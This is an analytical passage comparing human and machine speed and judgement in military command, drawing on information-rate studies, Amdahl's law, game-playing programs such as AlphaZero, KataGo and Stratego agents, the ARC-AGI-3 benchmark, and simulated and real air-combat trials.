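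Hick interpreted his result as a limit on how fast a person can transmit information, like the capacity of a telephone line. The psychologist Donald Laming rejected this interpretation in a passage quoted in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*. He pointed out that the signals in such experiments arrive one at a time, so they can't be coded in the elaborate way that the theory of channel capacity assumes. If Laming is right, the measured times could still be accurate, but they would not show that the brain has a fixed capacity.

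### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated an information rate for human behaviour in general. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Finger speed might be what limits typing, so they also looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A record holder inspected the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the record holder took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits a second. The estimate for professional players of the combat game *StarCraft* was also about 10 bits a second.

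The eyes supply far more than that. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-sensitive cone cells in one eye at about 1.6 billion bits a second. Only a tiny fraction of this affects what a person does. An officer looking at a crowded radar display has the same limitation, so adding data will not help unless something directs the officer's attention to the right part of the display.

The figure of 10 is approximate, since their own table gives 39 bits a second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the step-by-step part of human thinking at tens of bits a second. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate of 10 leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he called the argument "pretty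 airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection matters more for a fighter pilot's handling of an aircraft than for a commander's choice between plans.

A low information rate does not by itself make a decision slow. The choice between firing and holding carries a single bit of information, which would take a tenth of a second at 10 bits a second, yet a commander might reasonably think about it for an hour. Bits measure only how many options the final choice rules out, so they leave out the work of finding the right one.

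### Machine speed

Trained controllers are much faster than people at turning sensor readings into movement. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone that flies itself using a control network trained in simulation. Swift took 40 milliseconds to get from sensing to action, while expert human pilots took 220 on average. The drone in *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, to send its motors a new command every two milliseconds, although the full delay from a camera image to a movement is longer.

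Swift reacted faster than the three human champions it raced, but it still lost 10 of the 25 races. It was slower than the human pilot in only two of those losses, and lost the other eight by colliding with a gate or the other drone. The human pilots could slow down to avoid a crash when they were well ahead, but Swift took no account of its opponent's position and always flew for the fastest expected time.

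Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a reasoning model may produce thousands before it answers. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 54 tokens a second at its maximum reasoning setting and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced 52. At those speeds, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take more than three minutes. Even the slower missile would hit the ship before either model had finished.

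These models write much faster than people talk. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, 54 tokens a second is about 2,400 words a minute, which is 15 times the 160 words a minute that Zheng and Meister cite as a comfortable pace for a spoken presentation. But an experienced officer may recognise a situation in a second, without talking through it, so a model that deliberates at length can still be slower than the officer.

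A model could answer faster by reasoning less, but that would give up some of the deliberation that was the reason for using it. At 54 tokens a second, it could write about 540 tokens in the 10 seconds left against the faster missile, and about 3,000 in 55 seconds. Smaller models and dedicated hardware may also be faster than these public services. For missile defence, it makes more sense to use a narrow program for the immediate response and a language model beforehand to help write the program's rules.

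### When faster thinking shortens the cycle

Faster planning leaves the other steps of a strike, such as finding the target and moving weapons into place, as slow as before. Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole system, gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved step took, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. Suppose a strike cycle lasts 60 minutes and planning takes 19 of them, so p is 19/60. If a machine can plan in one minute, s is 19 and the whole cycle falls to 42 minutes, a speed-up of 1.43 times. Even instant planning would only cut it to 41 minutes.

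An advantage of 1.43 times could still matter. In seven hours, the side with the machine would complete ten cycles while its opponent completed seven, which could be enough to get inside the opponent's loop, in Boyd's sense. But this falls far short of the near-instantaneous loop that Allen and Husain predicted.

Writers who expect hyperwar could reply that planning's share of the time will change. If armed drones are already circling near their targets, weapons need little time to arrive. Suppose this cuts everything except planning from 41 minutes to 6. The cycle then takes 25 minutes with human planners and 7 with machine planning, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Fast machine planning therefore becomes more valuable as sensors and weapons get faster or move closer to the enemy, so today's strike cycles are not necessarily a permanent limit on what machines can gain.

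A rule that requires human approval everywhere would slow the 42-minute cycle only slightly, since two minutes of review would make it about 5 per cent longer. The same rule would make defence against the faster missile impossible, because a 15-second review would take longer than the 10 seconds available.

### What parallel minds can speed up

People seem unable to follow several lines of conscious thought at once. Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although examining them all at once would give a player a powerful advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for this limit is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about." A machine mind running many copies of itself would not have this limit.

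Suppose eight missiles approach a ship together and one officer needs five seconds to identify each. The officer would finish after 40 seconds, in time for the slower missiles but not the faster ones. Eight copies of a program, each as fast as the officer, would finish in five seconds. Eight officers could do the same, but a ship has limited room for people, while extra copies of a program need only computing power.

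Extra copies help identify many missiles at once, because identifying one does not depend on identifying another. But a plan with ten one-minute steps in a fixed order takes ten minutes however many copies work on it. A language model's reasoning has the same limitation, because each token depends on the ones before it.

In many real problems, copies can divide only part of the work between them. Amdahl's formula gives the resulting speed-up. If they can divide 80 per cent of a planning task, 100 copies make it 4.8 times faster. No number of copies can make it more than 5 times faster, because the other 20 per cent still takes as long as before.

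Combining the results takes time too. If 100 copies each write a 2,000-token plan, the model that compares them must process 200,000 tokens before it starts answering. Epoch AI, a research organisation, measured how long models take to produce their first token as prompts get longer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, the delay grew more and more steeply, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 followed a very different pattern. A headquarters could reduce the delay by asking each copy for a summary, but a summary may leave out the detail that makes one plan better than another.

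Some steps in war also depend on events outside the computer. Before deciding whether to attack a bridge again, a commander needs to know whether the first strike destroyed it. A thousand copies could prepare a response to each outcome while the aircraft is on its way, but they would still have to wait for the report to know which one to use.

### The slowest step in different kinds of combat

Cyber defence comes closest to the conditions in which faster thinking makes a large difference, because commands can cross a network in a fraction of a second. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that human review is becoming the step that causes defenders to lose. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the announcement of a software flaw and the first known attack using it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025,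 and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker's projection is less than a minute by 2028.

Those figures show that attackers are moving faster, but they do not prove that human review is always what slows defenders down. They measure the time to the first attack anywhere, and a particular network may be attacked later or never. Defenders also have to test a repair and install it. If that takes a week, removing a one-hour review saves less than 1 per cent of the total time. But software can disconnect an infected computer in seconds, and a person can reverse that later. The article limits its argument to particular decisions and says that people add value in most defence work, including planning and intelligence analysis.

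In close air combat, turning the aircraft often takes longer than deciding to turn. A fighter turning at 15 degrees a second needs 12 seconds to reverse direction, whether a human or a machine is flying it. But the pilot makes many small corrections during the turn, and the delays add up. If a fighter's controller had Swift's 180-millisecond advantage over human drone racers, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would travel 45 metres between the machine's reaction and the human's. Drone racing is only a partial guide to air combat, because the gates don't move and the drones aren't under fire.

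Missile defence depends more on how soon the ship detects the attack. Against the slower missile, the crew has time for a short discussion, and human judgement may be the longest step that the ship controls. Against the faster one, tracking and the interceptor's flight take 15 of the 25 seconds, and a discussion could easily use up the rest. Speeding up the program helps only until its running time fits into the remaining 10 seconds. After that, better tracking or earlier detection helps more.

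Movement is usually the slowest part of ground manoeuvre. A column travelling at 20 km an hour needs two hours to cover 40 km, however quickly its headquarters plans. If planning took another hour, planning instantly would cut the total from three hours to two, and a five-minute human review would then add only about 4 per cent. Individual vehicles can have much less time to react, because a drone may attack within seconds of coming into view. A battalion could therefore need automatic defences on its vehicles while its commander still has plenty of time to choose the route.

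## Whether machines can judge intuitively as well as reason

Reacting in 40 milliseconds is useful only if the reaction is usually right. For a warship facing a missile, getting it right mostly takes good tracking and well-chosen rules. But a fleet commander has to work out what the enemy intends from a few reports, some false, and may have little to go on except a sense of having seen something similar before. Many critics of machine command think machines fail at this, however fast they run.

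Their objection contains three claims: that programs need huge numbers of examples where a person needs a few, that they cannot come up with an explanation for a handful of odd clues, and that they fail in new situations. One could be true without the others. For example, a program might need millions of games to learn the board game Stratego and still be very good at guessing what its opponent is hiding.

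### Explaining a few odd clues

Hunter and Bowen (2023) make the most sweeping claim. *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* argues that war demands abduction (inferring a likely explanation from odd clues), while machine learning works by induction (generalising from past examples), and that induction cannot replace abduction. If they are right, more data and computing power will not make AI much more useful in tactical or strategic command.

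Induction infers a general rule from particular cases, while abduction infers a possible explanation for a puzzling result, and neither makes its conclusion certain. The computer science paper *Probabilistic Abduction* uses beans to show the difference. Someone who takes a handful of beans from a bag and sees that they are white can conclude by induction that all the beans in the bag are white. If we already know that all the beans in the bag are white, and we see someone holding white beans, we can conclude by abduction that those beans came from the bag.

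Suppose an enemy brigade halts short of an empty bridge. A commander may infer by induction that it lacks fuel, because brigades in past battles usually halted for that reason. But if scouts saw enemy engineers under the bridge the night before, the commander may suspect that they planted explosives and that the brigade stopped to lure others across. The commander can think of this without having seen or read about a similar battle.

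*Probabilistic Abduction* also restates this kind of inference in the language of machine learning. The standard way to weigh explanations is Bayes' theorem, which multiplies how likely each explanation was beforehand by how likely the clue would be if that explanation were true. Suppose a bean of unknown colour has a one in four chance of coming from the bag, where every bean is white, and otherwise comes from a heap where one in ten is white. If the bean turns out to be white, the bag scores 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 and the heap scores 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. Dividing the bag's score by the total, 0.25 / 0.325, gives a chance of about 77 per cent that the bean came from the bag.

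A program can easily do this calculation, but someone has already supplied both explanations. If the bean fell out of a passer-by's pocket, the calculation can't show that. So the dispute with Hunter and Bowen is mainly about whether a machine can come up with an explanation that nobody has given it.

They extend the problem beyond generals. The notes to their later interview on the podcast Angry Planet list "Targeting things is a command decision" as a topic. On that view, the objection would also apply to an officer approving single strikes. The objection is weaker for missile defence, where a fast, low track has only a few plausible explanations and the job is mostly to choose among them.

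### Skills, rules and creativity

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (2017), Missy Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, extends a scheme by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen to divide work by how much uncertainty it involves. Skill-based work consists of practised movements made within seconds of a signal, such as keeping an aircraft level. Rule-based work covers situations that someone foresaw. When a fire light comes on, for example, the pilot steadies the aircraft and then follows a checklist.

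People use knowledge-based reasoning when no rule fits. In 2009 a US Airways flight lost power in both engines after hitting birds soon after leaving New York. The captain had to work out quickly what the aircraft could still do, and chose to land on the Hudson River instead of trying for an airport. All 155 people on board survived. Cummings ranks expertise above knowledge-based reasoning, and describes it as the ability to judge an uncertain situation quickly without comparing every option.

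Cummings thought computers could do better than people at some tasks based on skills or rules, but that people were better where uncertainty was high. Her scheme therefore does not sort decisions by rank or speed. The captain had very little time, yet the decision was near the top of the scale. A missile defence officer can face the same problem if, during an attack, an airliner dives towards the ship with a broken transponder, the radio that identifies it.

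Some of Cummings's evidence is now old. She cited image-recognition research from 2012 in which a program correctly named objects from 22,000 categories only 15.8 per cent of the time. With 1,000 categories, other programs reached 60 to 70 per cent. The programs had trained on 10 million images, while people learn from far fewer. She also described expert judgement as beyond computers "for now", which is a weaker claim than Hunter and Bowen's. The critics disagree about what machines lack. Cummings thought people were better at induction, which Hunter and Bowen think machines can do.

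Kenneth Payne, a British scholar of strategy, described AI as limited in creativity. According to *Four Battlegrounds and I, Warbot* (Hoffman, 2023), a review of two books, Payne thinks AI can show exploratory creativity, which searches a known set of possibilities, and combinatorial creativity, which joins existing ideas. He does not think it can show transformative creativity, which a commander needs when a problem is new or when an old one requires a solution that nobody has conceived.

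For a navy that keeps losing ships to missiles, a better firing order would be an exploratory solution, a new way of pairing decoys with jamming would be a combinatorial one, and a way to win without sending large ships near the enemy's coast might be transformative. Payne concludes, in a line Hoffman quotes, that "Warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists". If so, machines could still handle much of an engagement.

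A more radical objection is that computers cannot be intelligent at all. An essay in Military Strategy Magazine presents an argument for this view by the AI researcher J. Mark Bishop. He draws on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Bishop infers that computation alone never produces understanding, so AI will always be prone to stupid mistakes, even as it keeps improving. The essay takes no side but urges strategists to consider that he may be right.

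The essay gives examples of stupid mistakes. An image program classified an apple as an iPod because of a label stuck to it. Marines sneaked past a detector built for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, by turning somersaults and hiding under cardboard boxes. These failures are serious whatever one thinks of Searle. A defeat by a machine counts whether or not the machine understood anything, so for military purposes Bishop's argument matters only if the lack of understanding leads to mistakes that an enemy can use.

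### Hill and Gerras on human intuition

Hill and Gerras reply to this kind of criticism in *Meat Versus Machines* (2024), the first of their three essays. They ask how good human intuition is, and find that people who praise it mean three different things by the word.

Metaphysical intuition is access to truth through God or a special place in the universe. Hill and Gerras set it aside because no test could persuade a believer to give it up. Evolutionary intuition is the gut feeling that helped human ancestors survive. It is quick, but it also leads people to think that the earth is flat and that attractive people are cleverer. One argument is that AI cannot have such feelings because it did not evolve. Hill and Gerras reply that a machine needs to reach good decisions but does not have to reach them as humans do.

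The psychologist Gary Klein, who takes expert intuition seriously, studied firefighters, nurses, pilots and soldiers at work. An experienced firefighter surveys a fire and recalls a similar one, then checks whether what worked before will work again. If it won't, the firefighter considers other options one at a time. Klein found this method fast and, when the best experts used it, extremely effective.

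Another psychologist, Paul Meehl, compared the predictions of clinical psychologists and other professionals with those of statistical formulas, many of them very crude, and found that the formulas did as well or better. A formula gives the same weight to the same facts every time, while experts who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Hill and Gerras conclude that human judgement is weakest in complex and noisy situations, which is where its defenders think it is most useful.

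Meehl's findings are good evidence against trusting experts too much, but weaker evidence for trusting a military AI. A formula that predicts how patients will fare needs records of earlier patients and what happened to them. No such records exist for kinds of war that have never happened. Modern AI may also lack the formula's consistency. Cummings points out that systems that reason with probabilities do not always respond the same way to the same input.

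Hill and Gerras also argued that AI no longer needs much data, citing models that take on a task after seeing a few examples or none. Those models had first been trained on enormous amounts of text, and in 2024 it was still doubtful how well they could handle something really unfamiliar. In the accompanying podcast, Hill and colleagues summarise the argument as "biology has no inherent advantages". That claim is a reasonable starting point for research, but a commander cannot use it to judge whether a particular system is ready.

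### Kahneman and Klein's conditions, for officers and machines

Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman would trust intuition only when the setting is regular and the person has had a chance to learn it. Hill and Gerras also require clear feedback soon after each decision. The firefighters Klein studied mostly met these conditions. A psychologist who predicts how a patient will be doing in five years gets little feedback, and it comes late.

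Officers in war are usually closer to the psychologist, because they have few chances to learn whether their judgements were right. Few generals fight more than one large war, and a second would likely involve a different enemy and different weapons. An attack may succeed because the plan was good or because the enemy had already decided to leave, and the general may never find out which. As Hill and Gerras note, people who make bad decisions in war may also not live to learn from them. Training helps, but what officers learn from exercises may not apply in war.

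A missile defence crew gets much clearer feedback, because each practice attack ends in a hit or a miss. The enemy can still make that practice less useful by introducing a missile that flies differently.

Machines trained in simulation meet all the conditions during training. The simulated world is perfectly regular, practice is nearly unlimited, and the program finds out the result of every battle. In a real war, the conditions apply again, and the program is in much the same position as the general. It has practised against a programmed enemy, so the quality of its intuition will depend on how closely the simulation matches the war, which is hard to check before the war starts.

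Hill and Gerras suggest that an AI has an advantage because it can survive its own mistakes. That could be important in a war with thousands of drone attacks, because software could learn from every hit and miss and pass the lesson to all the other drones overnight. But surviving would not help much at the level of the campaign, because a program that survived losing the fleet would have no second fleet to command.

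### How AlphaZero combines recognition and search

Games show what machine intuition can do under ideal conditions. The best-known example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Within 24 hours it played chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, better than any human.

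AlphaZero combines a neural network, which judges a position at a glance, with a search through possible future moves. To choose a move, it works as follows:

1. The network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and gives the position a value, which is an estimate of who will win.
2. The search follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet examined.
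3. The network judges that new position.
4. The search passes the new value back along the path and updates the average value of each move on it.
5. After many repetitions, the program plays the move that the search tried most often.

In the second step, the search has to divide its effort between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. Leaving out a constant, it picks the move with the highest score:

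score = average value + probability × √N / (1 + n)

N is the number of times the search has tried any move from the position, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. Suppose N is 100. The network gave one move a probability of 0.8, and that move has an average value of 0.20 after 88 tries. Its score is 0.20 + 0.8 × 10/89, or 0.29. The network gave the other move a probability of 0.2, and that move has an average value of 0.15 after 12 tries. Its score is 0.15 + 0.2 × 10/13, or 0.30, so the search tries it next. AlphaZero therefore mostly tries the moves its network initially favoured, but keeps checking the alternatives.

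The search also improves the network. After each game, the program adjusts the network so that its first impressions come closer to the moves the search selected and to the actual result, which gives the next search a better starting point. Similarly, a chess player who has studied a position for an hour can recognise the idea at once the next time. This is close to Herbert Simon's view of intuition as stored patterns, and AlphaZero is strong evidence that a machine can have intuition of that kind.

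If a program can learn to recognise what search has found, it may not need to search during play. DeepMind tested this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). The researchers took 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16, a program that searches deeply, judge every legal move in every position. This produced 15 billion judgements, which would have taken Stockfish about 24 years to make in sequence. The researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, to predict the judgements without searching.

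Without looking ahead, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. A refinement in *Stop Regressing* (2024) did about as well on chess puzzles as AlphaZero did with 400 rounds of search per move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another network also plays at grandmaster level without search. That network won all five games against a player rated above 2100, but five wins against someone below grandmaster strength are weak evidence that it plays at that level.

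This matters for combat because a machine can do the slow reasoning before the fight. A navy could let a program spend months searching for good responses to missile attacks, train a small network on the results, and put the network on a ship. The network would then respond quickly, with some of the benefit of the long search. It would not have that benefit against an attack that the search never considered.

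A language model that can discuss strategy fluently does not necessarily have the intuitive judgement that this kind of training develops. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reported that, as far as its authors knew, no language model had reached competition-level chess by reasoning in language. The best such model they named was OpenAI's o3, from 2025, so newer models may do better.

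### Strange play that beats Go programs

A Go program can be much better than people at ordinary positions and still be easy to fool. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker lets KataGo form a loop around some of the attacker's stones, then surrounds that loop. KataGo misjudges the danger to the loop until it is too late to save it.

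More deliberation did not solve the problem, since the attack could beat KataGo even when the program searched as many as 10 million positions per move. If the network rates a position as safe, the search explores it little, and any exploration relies on the same faulty judgement. One of the researchers also learned to play the attack without a computer's help and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

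KataGo's developer then trained it on examples of the attack. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a retrained attacker still won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. After the developer added more examples, another attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, which was searching 65,536 positions per move. The training helped, since the attackers won less often than against the original KataGo, but it did not lead to a general defence. The researchers also found a different attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones.

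These attackers could play against copies of KataGo as often as they liked, which an enemy in war might not be able to do. An enemy who never captures a machine commander's software would have to find its weaknesses in battle and take losses doing so. But thousands of drones running the same program would all have the same weakness, so the enemy would need to find it only once.

People also have blind spots, and generals have fallen for the same feint more than once. But different officers tend to have different blind spots, and an officer who sees a trick work will usually watch for it next time. The versions of KataGo in these tests did not learn between games. A system that can change during a war would be harder to exploit this way, though an enemy might deliberately teach it the wrong lesson.

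### Games with hidden information

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, so a machine's skill at them is little evidence that it can guess what an enemy is concealing. Stratego is closer to war because each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 hands in Texas hold'em poker. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepMind's DeepNash reached the level of human experts, but the best humans were still ahead.

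*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which won 15 of 20 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, drawing four and losing one. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and adapt, while Ataraxos could not adapt to him. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

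Ataraxos bears directly on the argument about abduction. One of its networks estimates what the opponent's pieces might be from how they have moved. The program then samples many possible arrangements, picking likelier ones more often, and plays each candidate move forward under each of them. It averages the results and shifts its choice towards the moves that did well. This takes about 1.26 seconds per move.

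This is inferring a hidden cause from clues, and Ataraxos does it better than any living person. But the only causes it can consider are arrangements of 40 known pieces. In Stratego, unlike in war, a piece never changes sides, and the opponent never stops trying to win because of an election at home. Hunter and Bowen's objection therefore still holds, but only for explanations that come from outside the game.

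Guinness reported in *Here's how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego* that DeepNash had already bluffed, although its researchers doubted that it had the states of mind the word suggests. An opponent who falls for the bluff loses the piece whether or not DeepNash has those states of mind.

The claim about huge samples is better supported. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000, so the program had roughly 900 times as much practice. The training cost only a few thousand dollars, so large samples are no obstacle where games are cheap to simulate. Sokota and colleagues claim practical value for problems where people can build "fast, accurate simulators". People may be able to do that for a missile's flight, but not for a hostile government's reaction to losing a battle.

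Stratego players take turns, unlike enemies in combat. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play an online war game in which both sides move at once, every half second. Each player gathers an army and tries to capture the enemy's general, but can see only the squares next to their own territory. A feint can draw the opponent's army to one side while the real attack goes round the other.

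The program learned only from wins and losses, without human examples, over seven days on four graphics processors. In two months of public play it won 82.5 per cent of 1,147 rated games. Running on a laptop, it beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. Some of the margin may come from speed, because a person has to keep making good moves twice a second. Even so, the player widely regarded as the best ever won about a quarter of the games against it.

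Straka and colleagues also looked inside the network for signs of how it locates the hidden general. One component directs most of its attention to a small patch of the map. After the armies had met but before the general came into view, that patch contained the general on 32 per cent of turns, against 1.6 per cent for a random guess. In one game, this attention moved away from nearby locations as time passed without an attack, possibly because an enemy who had started nearby would have arrived by then.

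A good staff officer draws the same kind of conclusion from something that has not happened. Straka and colleagues say they have not established whether this component affects the program's moves. The range of possibilities is also small, as in Stratego, because the general must be on a grid of at most 23 by 23 squares.

### Learning an unfamiliar environment

Ataraxos and the Generals.io program had played their games millions of times before they played a human, so their results can't show whether machines fail when a situation is new. The best-known test of that claim is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player "is never told the objective nor provided instructions". It has to try things, work out how the game behaves, and decide what would count as winning.

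The score is meant to reflect how quickly a player learns. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on its previous contest, the score should let readers compare people and machines by the number of actions they need. A program that finds the solution only after thousands of random moves should therefore score badly.

At first the results strongly supported the critics. People could solve every game, while the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. That month *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the series, took the poor results on an earlier preview as a sign that AI could not learn independently, an ability central to human intelligence. Hill and Gerras's remark that AI had outgrown its need for data looked premature.

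But a low score at a test's launch is a poor guide to what later models can do. ARC-AGI-1, the first test in the series, requires solvers to find the rule behind a few worked examples. Most AI approaches scored below 20 per cent for five years. In 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, the winner of a contest that limited computing resources reached 55.5 per cent.

The launch result therefore does not show that AI cannot learn an unfamiliar environment from limited experience. The games also require something like abduction, since the player must guess an unstated goal from a few odd reactions on the screen. Hunter and Bowen held that more data and computing power could not give AI this ability, so a high score on ARC-AGI-3 would count against their view. They could reply that war, unlike a designed puzzle, has no solution that someone has already thought of.

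The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also designed to be easy for people to learn. Players can discover the rules of each game, and every action produces a visible result. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the setting is regular and the feedback is quick. A player who doesn't understand the game can be confident that exploring will help, which a commander in a confusing battle cannot assume.

Nobody in these games tries to mislead the player. If a door opens when the player touches a blue square, it will open next time too. In war, an enemy who noticed that a commander had learned this rule would put a mine behind the door. Stratego and Generals.io do test deception, but their rules never change. A machine that is good at both kinds of test has therefore still not shown that it can learn new rules while an opponent is deceiving it about them.

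The games also lack the time pressure of combat, because they are turn-based and do not advance until the player moves. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that the organisers of the contest on the preview version allowed eight hours for a run through three games. A reasoning model can spend minutes on a move, far longer than it would have when defending a ship against missiles. The score is based on the number of actions, so a model that acts well loses no points for thinking for an hour first.

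A wrong move in ARC-AGI-3 also does little harm. It uses up an action and usually teaches the player something, so trial and error is a sensible way to learn. An air defence program cannot use trial and error to identify a track it does not recognise, because firing on it could destroy an airliner.

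## Contests between AI and trained people in flight and battle planning

Armed forces have also tested software against military professionals who fight or plan battles. Most of these contests have involved fighter pilots or air battle managers, who direct aircraft from a control room or a radar plane. The software has usually won. What these results mean for tactical command depends on what each side could see, who scored the contest, and whether the software made better decisions or only operated its controls faster.

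### AlphaDogfight

A dogfight is air combat at a range where the pilots can see each other's aircraft. In 2020 eight teams entered programs in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a DARPA tournament of one-on-one dogfights between simulated F-16 fighters. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the entry from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat the other seven and then won 5–0 against an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger.

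Banger was a strong opponent, a graduate of the Air Force Weapons School with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*. Heron's program had learned from at least 4 billion training examples. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reported that Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to counter the program's attacks with evasive manoeuvres. This saved him from a quick defeat, but he never fired a shot.

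The programs had better information about their opponent than Banger did. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an account from Lockheed Martin's second-placed team, says the simulation gave each program the opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor error. Banger flew with a joystick and had to find the other aircraft by looking through a virtual-reality headset. According to C4ISRNET, experts commenting on the event told viewers that perfect information is never available in the field.

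The simulation had no bullets. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet (about 150 to 900 metres). The damage depended on the distance:

damage per second = (3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

The rate was 1 at 500 feet, 0.5 at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, and a round that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

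Steady aim matters under these rules because the cone is only about 17 feet across at 500 feet, roughly half the wingspan of an F-16. The programs could adjust their controls 50 times a second, or 11 times in the 231 milliseconds of an average human button press. The practical difference is smaller because a good pilot anticipates where the target will be, but it is still large when the target has to stay inside a narrow cone.

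There is direct evidence that Heron's program won more by aim than by tactics. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commentated for DARPA, said it often made an error in basic manoeuvring, turning away from the enemy aircraft towards where it expected that aircraft to go. It recovered because of its "superior aiming ability" and because its opponents took the bait. Mock also said it took shots that pilots would never take in training. A collision in a simulator does no physical harm, so a program can use attacks that pilots have learned to avoid.

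A 5–0 score is also less decisive than it looks. A program that would win 55 per cent of rounds in the long run would win five out of five about once in 20 attempts. Heron's program had recorded 213 kills against other programs and died 16 times, so it won about 93 per cent of those fights. A pilot as good as its average computer opponent would have lost all five rounds about 70 per cent of the time, so the score cannot show that Banger was worse than those programs. But luck is an unlikely explanation for the human defeat, because Banger never fired and Lockheed's program also beat a Weapons School graduate 5–0.

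Lockheed's program made something like tactical choices. Three networks were each trained for a different part of a fight, and a fourth selected which of them should fly at each moment. Its designers used expert knowledge to decide what behaviour to reward during training, so some of its tactics came from people.

A test could separate tactics from reflexes by delaying the program's controls by about 200 milliseconds and giving it imperfect sensors. If the program still won, it would be choosing better manoeuvres. AlphaDogfight had a more modest purpose. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organisers wanted to find out whether programs could learn basic fighter manoeuvres at all. They could, but a gun duel without wingmen, missiles or ground defences cannot show whether a program can identify when to avoid a fight.

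### Drone racing

Swift, the racing drone, won 15 of its 25 races against human champions in June 2022, and faster reactions do not seem to explain its whole advantage. It left the start about 0.12 seconds before the humans on average, but its fastest race beat the best human time by about half a second. It gained much of the rest by turning more tightly. Better route choice probably helped, though quick corrections also let a drone fly closer to a gate without hitting it.

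In April 2025, the drone described in *MonoRace*, from Delft University of Technology, beat three human champions in a knockout in Abu Dhabi. It used a single forward-facing camera, much like the view human racers get through their goggles, so it did not win by having a better view of the course. But a knockout involves few races, and one crash can decide it.

Racing is a good test of whether software trained in simulation can control a real machine at its physical limits. It tests little tactical judgement, because everyone knows the course and the best plan is almost always to finish as quickly as possible without crashing. A fighter pilot has to decide whether to attack, leave or wait for help, and flying faster may be the wrong choice in each case.

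### From the simulator to real aircraft

AI software began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE program achieves world first for AI in aerospace* (2024) describes the first dogfighting tests in the air between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a human. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over. DARPA did not publish who won, so the flights are evidence that the software could handle a real jet close to another one, but not that it could beat the human pilot.

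Frank Kendall, who had warned that a side with a human in the loop would lose, flew in the X-62A on 2 May 2024 while Secretary of the Air Force. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that worked on the programme, said the team had been running tests for the flight since April. The flight showed that Kendall and his staff trusted the software enough to put him on board. In July 2026, he made a more limited claim than his earlier one, saying that machines can outperform human operators in some instances (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*).

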